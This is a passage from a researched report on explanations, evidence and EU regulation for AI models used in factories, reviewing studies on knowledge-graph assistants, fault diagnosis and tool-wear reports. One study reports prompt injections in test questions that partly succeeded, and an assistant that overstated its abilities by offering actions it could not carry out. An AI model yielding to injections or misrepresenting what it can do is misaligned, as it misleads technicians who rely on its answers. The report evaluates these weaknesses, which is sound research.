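Bayer and colleagues let the language model choose each step of the search rather than write SPARQL queries, because the queries would be another source of error. But choosing the steps can also cause errors. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes a more restrictive design for tracing protection signals through a plant's control logic. Its software offers eight known operations and combines them in fixed plans. The paper argues that letting a language model plan the search would add a variable source of failure without making the interface more useful.

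Fixed plans suit questions that engineers can foresee, such as when somebody last dressed the tips. A free search can handle less predictable questions but is harder to test in advance. A plant could use fixed plans for routine questions and keep the free search for the rest.

### What the ratings measured

Twenty people with professional experience in AI rated the screw system's answers. Each judged eight answers in the role of a developer and eight in the role of a factory worker. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how helpful, understandable and well structured it was, and on whether its length was appropriate.

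The scores were generally middling to high. Participants gave slightly higher and more consistent scores in the developer role than in the worker role. As workers, they were less satisfied with the length of answers to complex questions, and unexplained technical terms sometimes confused them. They wanted a short summary first, then the details.

Bayer and colleagues checked that the answers were correct before anyone rated them, so that the scores would reflect only the presentation. This was a sensible way to study the writing, but the scores don't measure how often the system is right or whether a reader would notice a wrong answer, since the raters saw only correct ones.

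The "workers" in the study were AI professionals imagining what a worker would want, and they probably understood terms such as "random forest" better than most people on a shop floor. Bayer and colleagues say that their explanations support better decisions in manufacturing, but the study didn't measure any decisions, such as whether to stop the robot or change a screw. It also had no comparison group that received the same information without the language model.

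### Missing facts and ambiguous questions

The researchers also tested the system with 24 questions designed to expose weaknesses. They used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current language models are far more capable and might avoid some of the errors. The researchers describe the results in words and don't give an error rate for each type of question.

The system connected tasks, models and datasets well when the graph contained the necessary facts. It usually corrected false assumptions, and it rejected questions clearly about other subjects. However, it often overstated its abilities and offered help with actions it couldn't carry out. A technician who asked such a system to hold back a doubtful part might wrongly assume that it had done so.

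Some questions contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a language model ignore its rules. The system did not always reject them, and some partly succeeded before it returned to the facts. This would be more serious in a system that could change machine settings than in one that only answers questions.

When a question was ambiguous, the system tended to guess what the user meant. Asked which task was easier, it answered that picking up screws was easier than placing them. The researchers wanted it to ask what "easier" meant, since a task could be easy for the robot but hard to model.

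The system gave two main reasons. The first, that placing a screw involves holes at different angles, is reasonable. The second was that the graph linked four models to placement and none to picking, which the system took as a sign that picking was simpler. But perhaps nobody had built a model for picking yet, or nobody had added one to the graph.

The language model treated a missing fact as evidence instead of as unknown. In the welding plant, the same mistake could lead it to state that nobody has dressed the tips when only the maintenance record is missing. The technician might then stop the line to dress tips that were already fresh. A more careful answer would be that the graph contains no record of dressing since a given time, which allows for a colleague having forgotten to log one. A better language model may be more likely to write this, but it can't recover the missing record.

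### How far to search

*Trustworthy-by-Design Generative AI Assistants for Industrial Troubleshooting* (Jadhav, Papadakis and Baryannis, 2026) describes an assistant for a company that makes products to order. The company's technical knowledge is spread across manuals, diagrams, letters and experienced staff. Language models extracted facts from the documents, and experts checked these facts before they went into a knowledge graph. At the time of the study, the graph had 1,033 nodes and 1,059 links and covered only part of the company's documents.

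The assistant divides the work among seven components called agents. One, for example, checks the user's assumptions against the graph. Another follows links from machine parts to known faults and solutions to suggest possible causes. A separate agent handles all retrieval from the graph.

Jadhav and colleagues compared two ways to retrieve facts. The simpler one finds entries similar in meaning to the question. The other starts from those entries and follows their links for a set number of steps. An expert asked 20 questions, and the researchers checked the answers against the company's design manuals, counting partial answers as wrong.

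| Retrieval method | Correct answers (of 20) | Average retrieval time |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning only | 12 | 0.33 s |
| Following links for 2 steps | 15 | 0.77 s |
| Following links for 4 steps | 17 | 0.71 s |
| Following links for 6 steps | 16 | 0.77 s |

The weld example shows why the number of steps matters. Gun 7 is one step from weld 4711, tips 31 are two steps away, the dressing is three, and its time is four. A two-step search would miss the fact the technician needs most. But every other weld that gun 7 has made is also only two steps from weld 4711, so a search that follows every link would collect a huge number of irrelevant records. Jadhav and colleagues similarly found that the deeper searches sometimes added noise.

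Both methods searched the same graph, so the comparison does not test the effect of domain context. It suggests that following links helps, but 20 questions are too few to be sure. The similar-meaning search and the four-step search must have given different results on at least five questions. Even if the four-step search did better on exactly five and tied on the rest, two equally good methods that differed on five questions would have all five favour the same method about 6% of the time.

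Experts also rated the answers that the four-step search produced for more complex questions. They gave full marks for correctness in 48 of 71 ratings, partial marks in eight and no marks in 15. Every answer they marked as incorrect was also incomplete, and their comments pointed to missing items.

Omissions are particularly hard to notice in fluent text. If a machine fault has six possible causes and the assistant lists four, the answer still looks complete. The graph also has barely more links than nodes, so the assistant has few other ways to reach a fact when a link is missing. Jadhav and colleagues write that citing graph entries keeps the answers grounded in verified rules, but an answer containing only verified facts can still mislead if it omits the one that matters.

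### Fault locations in car tests

A language model can also receive a list of likely causes that software has already ranked. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026) applies this approach to hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect control hardware to a simulated vehicle. The researchers deliberately introduced faults by scaling a signal wrongly, then tried to locate each one.

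The software first compares every signal with a recording of a healthy run. The graph specifies which signals belong to each possible fault location and how a fault there can spread. A battery fault, for instance, can also disturb the electric motor. In slightly simplified notation, each location *c* receives the score

*S*(*c*) = α[*w*₁*P*(*c*) + *w*₂*D*(*c*) + *w*₃*G*(*c*)] + (1 − α)*R*(*c*).

*P* measures how abnormal the location's main signal is, *D* does the same for other signals directly connected to it, and *G* for signals further downstream. *R* is the support from similar past recordings, and α sets the weight of the current signals relative to those recordings. *P* and *D* have the largest weights among the signal terms so that strong downstream effects don't hide the source. The language model receives the ranked locations with the supporting evidence, then returns its own ranking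 and an explanation.

The two best language models named the right location first for 90% of the time windows from a petrol engine and 94% of those from an electric vehicle. In another engine test, with 60 windows, one of these models was right for 83% of them. When the software combined the windows from each recording, it identified the fault correctly in all 13.

The task was fairly narrow. Each recording had a single fault of the same general type, with only five possible locations in the engine and three in the electric vehicle. The researchers didn't test the system without the graph or report the accuracy of the ranking that the software passed to the language model. The language model may have done little more than repeat the top candidate and describe the evidence for it.

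Other results give some indication of where the accuracy came from. Similar past cases alone put the right engine location first only half the time. The electric vehicle had just one recording per location, and the researchers removed the tested recording from the examples, so the remaining cases all had faults elsewhere. The system was still right for 17 of 18 windows, so it must have relied on the current signals and their links to locations.

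This still doesn't show that the system needed knowledge of how faults spread. A much simpler rule, choosing the location whose own signals are most abnormal, would have been right in both the engine and battery examples from the paper. In the engine example, the faulty signal had an abnormality score of 20, while the next highest was 4.5. In the battery example, the most abnormal signal was the battery's temperature.

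None of these three systems comes with a comparison that isolates the effect of the graph. Researchers could make one by giving the same language model the same questions with the graph, with the original documents and with neither, then counting the correct answers under each condition.

### When text goes beyond the evidence

*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* compares reports written with and without evidence, although the evidence doesn't come from a knowledge graph. In the study, a neural network uses vibration readings to classify a cutting tool's wear as incipient, normal or severe. A language model then writes a report for the person who decides whether to replace the tool.

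In one version, the language model received only the predicted wear and the network's confidence. Of the 349 reports that the checking software could read, 228 (65%) contained claims about influential inputs or trends that had no basis in this information. These reports could look like proper explanations, although the language model had been given nothing about how the network made its prediction.

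The full system gives the language model a record with the five most influential inputs, their recent trends, a second model's prediction and a recommended action, which the language model can't change. The action is to continue, replace the tool or have someone review the case. With this record but only brief instructions, 126 of 552 reports passed the checks on facts and completeness, and none gave the recommended action. When the instructions were detailed, 550 reports passed every check, and the software couldn't read the format of the other two.

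Two other language models passed 543 and 551 of the 552 cases. Most of the failures were timeouts, and the three models made only one factual error, a wrong number. The choice of language model seems to make little difference when software calculates the facts and the model only reports them.

This is strong evidence for giving a language model a record to report from, but weak evidence for domain context, because the record describes the prediction and contains no maintenance history or information about the job. The instructions also prohibit the language model from suggesting physical causes. This restriction is sensible because three of the network's ten inputs are average vibration readings, which mainly reflect sensor drift, so an explanation that blamed a worn cutting edge could sound right and be false. The system is reliable partly because it leaves out process knowledge that an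 engineer might want.

A report can also match its record perfectly when the prediction is wrong. The network's F1 score was about 98% on tools it had partly seen in training but 56% on new ones. In one case from a second dataset, the prediction was severe wear when the wear was normal, and all the most influential inputs supported the mistake. The software flagged the case for low confidence, so the report recommended a manual check. Without the flag, the explanation would have made the false alarm more convincing.

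Three engineers with more than ten years' experience each compared reports for 100 cases without knowing how they were produced. The other reports came from two templates that insert the same facts into fixed sentences. The better template groups the inputs by whether they support the prediction, summarises the trends and adjusts its tone to the recommended action.

| Engineers' average rating (1–5) | Basic template | Better template | Language model |
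|---|---|---|---|
| Clear what to do next | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in deciding | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |

The better template achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's improvement over the basic template, and it took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with about ten seconds for the language model. A plant that always needs the same question answered could therefore get most of the benefit without a language model. The engineers didn't know the true wear, and the study didn't measure whether the reports led them to replace the right tools.

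The choice of language model matters much more when it has to make the diagnosis itself. In *S2S-FDD*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested language models on 13 faults from an experimental plant that pumps air, water and oil. Software described the abnormal sensor readings in words, and a language model compared the descriptions with information about known faults. It could also request data from more sensors. The most accurate model identified ten faults and the two least accurate identified three each, though all the models tested are now old.

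In one case, the water line was blocked, but one of the least accurate models diagnosed a blocked air line. According to its explanation, two pressure readings "align with the expected behavior of a blockage in the air line". One of those pressures was falling, but a blocked air line would have made it rise. The model was right only in the three cases where the air line was blocked, so it would have scored the same by giving that diagnosis every time.

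The explanation named real sensors and sounded technical, so someone in a hurry might well have accepted it. An operator could catch the error by checking whether the pressure was rising or falling. To make this easy, the screen would have to show the readings next to the text.

### More felt understanding and trust

Generated text can make people feel that they understand a prediction better. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 people recruited online. Participants saw seven displays made with methods such as SHAP, LIME and heatmaps, once without added text and once with text from GPT-5.6 Sol. One display was about manufacturing quality and another about a circuit board. The others covered subjects such as credit risk and bike rentals.

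After each display, participants rated how far they agreed that they understood the model and trusted its prediction, from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Display only | Display and text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

The trust ratings in the table differ by only 0.25 because of rounding. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios. An earlier test with 63 people and text from GPT-4o found similar increases. Half of the participants saw the text first and half saw it second, so the order is unlikely to explain the result. These results are good evidence that the text raised the ratings, but they don't show that people would rely on the models more appropriately.

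Participants didn't have to accept or reject any predictions, and the researchers didn't measure whether trust rose more for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Suppose a model is right nine times out of ten. One explanation might raise trust by 0.4 points when the model is right and lower it by 1 point when it is wrong, for an average change of

0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.26.

Another explanation might raise trust by 0.26 points every time. The average would be the same, but unlike the first explanation, this one wouldn't help people notice mistakes, and it could even lead an inspector to accept a bad part she would otherwise have questioned.

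Participants rated their own understanding, so those scores have the same weakness. Almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues point out that the text may have helped people understand the displays or only given them the illusion of understanding. They could have distinguished the two by asking factual questions, such as which input had lowered a prediction.

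Besides explaining the prediction for the circuit board, the text told participants how much heatmaps had improved inspectors' accuracy in the Siemens experiment. The researchers had instructed the language model to include such improvements where available. The figures were correct, but they didn't indicate whether this board was defective, and the same endorsement of heatmaps could appear next to a wrong prediction.

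Perceived understanding increased most in this scenario, by 0.53 points. The experiment can't separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the instructions on how to read the heatmap. It also didn't include a human-written caption, which might have explained the colours just as well. Truss and colleagues recommend testing comprehension, error detection and actual reliance before using generated explanations where mistakes are costly.

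## What else can justify trust in a factory model?

Technicians trust an ultrasonic thickness gauge because somebody regularly checks it against blocks of known thickness, even though few of them could explain how it works. A plant could likewise ask for proof that a machine-learning model works, whether or not anyone can explain it. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain.

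The objection is hard to dismiss because added explanations can raise people's trust without showing that the predictions deserve it. Instead of an explanation, a plant can ask for a record of past performance, a margin of error for each prediction, a model simple enough to read, or a certificate.

### Parallel running

In parallel running, the model receives live data and records a verdict on every part, but the existing inspection still determines what happens to the part. Nobody on the line sees the model's verdicts, so they can't influence the inspectors. An engineer at Infineon wanted a parallel run like this before relying on AI.

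After some weeks, staff determine which parts were actually defective and compare the model's verdicts with those findings. Inspectors also make mistakes, so when they disagree with the model, the plant has to settle the question with a better test, such as tearing the weld apart. It should also test some of the parts that both passed, because both may have missed the same defect.

Suppose the inspectors found 80 real defects and the model found 90, including 72 of the inspectors' 80. The model therefore caught 90% of the defects the inspectors found. If it also caught 90% of all defects, there were about 100 in total. Together, the inspectors and the model found 98, so both missed about two. This estimate assumes that the defects inspectors miss are no harder for the model to find than any others. A faint crack is probably hard for both, so the true number missed is likely higher.

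A run without errors also proves less than it seems to. If a model's true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A model with an error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error. If a model makes no errors in 300 cases, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after an error-free test is 3 divided by the number of cases.

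| Cases without an error | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the plant would need 473 cases with only one error to bring it back to 1%.

The test cases also have to include enough defects. On a line where one part in 1,000 is defective, 300 parts picked at random contain no defects 74% of the time. A program that approved everything would then have a perfect record. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of defects, the plant needs 300 defective parts, which would take about 300,000 parts to collect. The plant can save time by using old rejects or making defects on purpose, but these may be easier to spot than the ones that normally occur.

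The calculation also requires the cases to be independent. If 300 defective castings came from ten damaged moulds, with 30 nearly identical castings from each, they may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases. Ten cases without an error only put the error rate below 26%.

Even a long record covers only the conditions in which the plant collected it. The update to the resizing software made a detector miss far more defects, but it would not have changed the detector's earlier record. Lee and colleagues say models do poorly on new machines and lines partly because the data changes and partly because there are too few labelled examples from the new setting. Each line therefore needs its own trial. After any change to the camera, lighting, material or software, staff can retest the model on a stored set of parts with known defects, provided they photograph the parts again.

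Parallel running can establish whether a model is accurate enough to install, which an explanation can't. But because nobody sees the model's verdicts, it can't show how people will use them. Workers at Siemens often overruled correct verdicts when they saw only a score, so a plant also needs a trial in which inspectors see the model's output. A good record also wouldn't help the technician with the narrow weld, because knowing that the model is right 99% of the time gives her no reason to suspect the wear counter.

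For predictive maintenance, parallel running also shows the plant which machines really fail, because nobody acts on the alerts. Once technicians start replacing bearings because of an alert, replacing a sound bearing can look like preventing a breakdown. The drawback is that the plant may have to let some machines break.

### A margin for each prediction

A track record gives one error rate for many cases, but a technician has to decide about one weld. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, adds a margin of error to each prediction. It works with any model, including a vendor's black box, as long as the plant has measured the true values for some cases that the model did not train on.

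Suppose the plant tears apart 19 recent welds and compares their widths with the model's predictions. Sorted from smallest to largest, the last three errors are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 mm. For an interval that should contain the true width 90% of the time, the software picks the error at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18,

where *n* is the number of measured welds, α is the accepted share of failures, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 18th smallest error is 0.5 mm, so the interval for the narrow weld is 4.0 ± 0.5 mm, or 3.5 to 4.5 mm.

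If the new weld comes from the same conditions as the 19 measured ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the errors are sorted. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest measured error is therefore 18 in 20. This doesn't depend on how the model works or how accurate it is, although an inaccurate model gets a wide interval.

For a model that sorts parts into "good" and "defective", the method returns a set of possible labels. If the set contains both, the plant can send the part to an inspector.

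However, the 90% is an average. With only 19 measured welds, there is about an 8% chance that the intervals will contain the true width less than 80% of the time. With 999, the real figure would usually be within two points of 90%, but few plants would tear apart that many joints.

The average can also hide a group for which the intervals are poor. If they succeed for 95% of ordinary welds but only 45% of welds on a new type of steel, and one weld in ten is on the new steel, the overall rate is

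0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The plant can calculate a separate margin for the new steel, but somebody has to know that the steel matters and record which welds were made on it.

The most important assumption is that new data resemble the old. If all 19 measured welds had a correct wear count, the narrow weld differs from them because nobody reset its wear counter. It might be 5.2 mm wide, but the interval would still run from 3.5 to 4.5 mm. A precise-looking margin could make the technician more confident in a wrong number.

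Uncertainty estimates can provide the confidence scores that development engineers asked for, but they don't identify the cause of a narrow weld. The plant can use them to detect a change in conditions only if it keeps measuring new welds and counting how many fall outside their intervals.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining black boxes when mistakes have serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

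Rudin also rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data is a properly prepared table of meaningful measurements. She reasons that many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Another of her arguments concerns information that isn't in the data. People find it hard to combine such information with a black box's output, because they can't tell what the model has already taken into account. Suppose the plant used this invented formula for weld width:

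width = 5.6 mm − 0.05 mm × (welds since dressing / 100) − 0.1 mm × (current shortfall / 0.1 kA).

With 2,600 welds on the counter and a current 0.3 kA below normal, the model gives 5.6 − 1.3 − 0.3 = 4.0 mm. A technician who knows that her colleague dressed the tips about 200 welds ago can recalculate this as 5.6 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 5.2 mm.

The technician could also enter the corrected count into a black-box neural network and run it again, if the screen allows it, but she would first have to realise that the count matters. The formula makes this obvious. SHAP would also have ranked wear first, but it would not have shown how much a corrected count would change the prediction.

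Images are a bigger problem for Rudin's position, since nobody can write a short formula over a million pixels. D2Neighbors, the detector that compares photographs, is about as simple as an image model gets, yet it took specialists to discover that it relies on fine detail. A person who can follow each step of a calculation may still miss the combined effect of 150,000 steps.

People may also overlook errors in readable models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had participants estimate apartment prices with a model. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The participants were not price experts, so an experienced welder might do better with a model of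 welding.

Direct comparisons of simple and complex models from industry are limited. In Bosch's welding test, linear regression performed best on one machine and a neural network on another, but the linear model used specially prepared inputs, so it wasn't necessarily easy to understand. D2Neighbors matched the more sophisticated PatchCore before the software update, but only on products chosen because D2Neighbors did well on them.

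A broader comparison supports Rudin for tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of additive model, which add up one readable curve per input, against seven common machine-learning models on 20 standard datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. These were general benchmarks, though, so a plant would have to repeat the comparison on its own data. It should also test the models on machines whose data was not used in training. The tool-wear network did far worse on new tools than on tools that had supplied some of its training data, and such a drop could easily outweigh a small difference between two candidate models.

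Where an interpretable model is accurate enough, the plant no longer needs SHAP or LIME, and nobody has to wonder whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The plant still needs the maintenance log, because the formula lets the technician correct a wrong count but doesn't show her that it is wrong.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI according to risk, and its Machinery Regulation sets safety rules for machines sold in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both in July 2026, so many older summaries are out of date.

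Apart from its outright bans, the AI Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. A factory system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party safety assessment, or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as managing workers.

The amended law defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Union added in a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding on its own, that systems used only to optimise performance or to control quality in ways unrelated to safety do not have a safety function.

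The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of safety components, such as a camera system that detects a person in a robot's cell and stops the robot, or software that detects wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone. Ordinary quality control doesn't count as a safety component unless a failure would be dangerous, and a purely financial loss isn't considered a danger. The guidelines date from May, before the amendment, and are not binding. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

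| Factory system | Probable status | When the main AI-specific rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot when a person comes near | Safety component | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Wear monitoring for a press's brake | Safety component | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Software that rates workers or assigns jobs by their behaviour | High-risk worker management | 2 December 2027 |
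| Inspection for ordinary defects | Not high-risk, unless failure is dangerous | No high-risk rules |
| Wear monitoring for a cutting tool | Not high-risk, unless failure is dangerous | No high-risk rules |

The weld-width model is harder to classify, because a weak weld could endanger someone in the finished car. But under the guidelines, danger is assessed in the context of the product that the AI is part of, which here is the welding equipment, not the car body. The model would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk category.

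The two safety components in the table come under the Machinery Regulation because the amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Machines will have to meet its general safety requirements for about 18 months without the added AI rules.

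Trade unionists have criticised this gap. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to detect the driver's colleague and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. The Machinery Regulation already requires software with a safety function to record data about its safety decisions and keep them for a year. But these records are meant for authorities checking whether the machine complies, so they may not help the driver.

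The Commission has to carry over requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It also has to carry over a duty to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output. This duty is the closest the rules come to requiring explanations for people who run machines. The rules don't prescribe SHAP, heatmaps or any other method, and clear instructions with accuracy figures might be enough in some cases.

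AI systems that manage workers have stricter rules because they may affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights (*Recital 57*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that routine tools with little impact can fall outside this category. A schedule that assigns jobs to machines should be unaffected, but one that gives tired workers lighter tasks could face more rules because it may count as allocating work by individual behaviour or traits.

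The European Union already requires companies that provide or use AI, including ordinary inspection and maintenance models, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. These measures must take into account what people know and the setting in which they use the system. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026, so companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

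The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers only decisions that are based on the high-risk uses in Annex III, as the European Commission's *Article 86* confirms, and that significantly affect a person. An operator can't use it to demand the reasons for a rejected casting or a maintenance alert. It also doesn't cover safety components of machines, since they are not an Annex III use.

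A worker could use the right to explanation if, for example, her employer refused her a promotion because of an AI performance rating. Under *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, she could ask what role the system played and what the "main elements of the decision taken" were. A list of SHAP values would be neither required nor sufficient to explain her employer's decision.

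Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendment left it unchanged. But the rules that classify worker-management systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so probably no one can use the right before then. Systems already on the market by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. A worker rated by an older system may therefore have to wait longer.

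The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a separate right to information about certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide an explanation. The GDPR protects people and their data, so it doesn't help with a decision about a weld. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still being negotiated when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

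### Certificates and insurance

A certificate can show that a manufacturer managed risks, documented its system and tested it, which helps a buyer who can't examine a vendor's model. But it applies to the system as assessed, and a model can meet every requirement and still do badly with a particular plant's lighting or steel. The European Commission notes that manufacturers of some products may do the assessment themselves, without an outside inspector, if they follow harmonised standards, which are official technical standards for meeting the law.

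Few such standards exist for AI so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and are still developing the rest. A vendor that advertises a model as compliant with the AI Act in 2026 may therefore be relying on its own reading of the requirements.

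Insurance covers some of the cost of mistakes. The reinsurer Munich Re's aiSure policies pay out when a model performs worse than agreed. To price a policy, an insurer has to estimate how often the model fails and what each failure costs. Suppose 1,000 defective parts reach a model each year, and every one it misses costs €990. At a miss rate of 1%, the expected cost is €9,900 a year, but at 26% it is €257,400. The insurer therefore has good reason to ask for the results of parallel running and for notice of any change to the cameras or software. A payout could compensate the plant for a ruined batch, but it wouldn't help the technician decide what to do with the weld.
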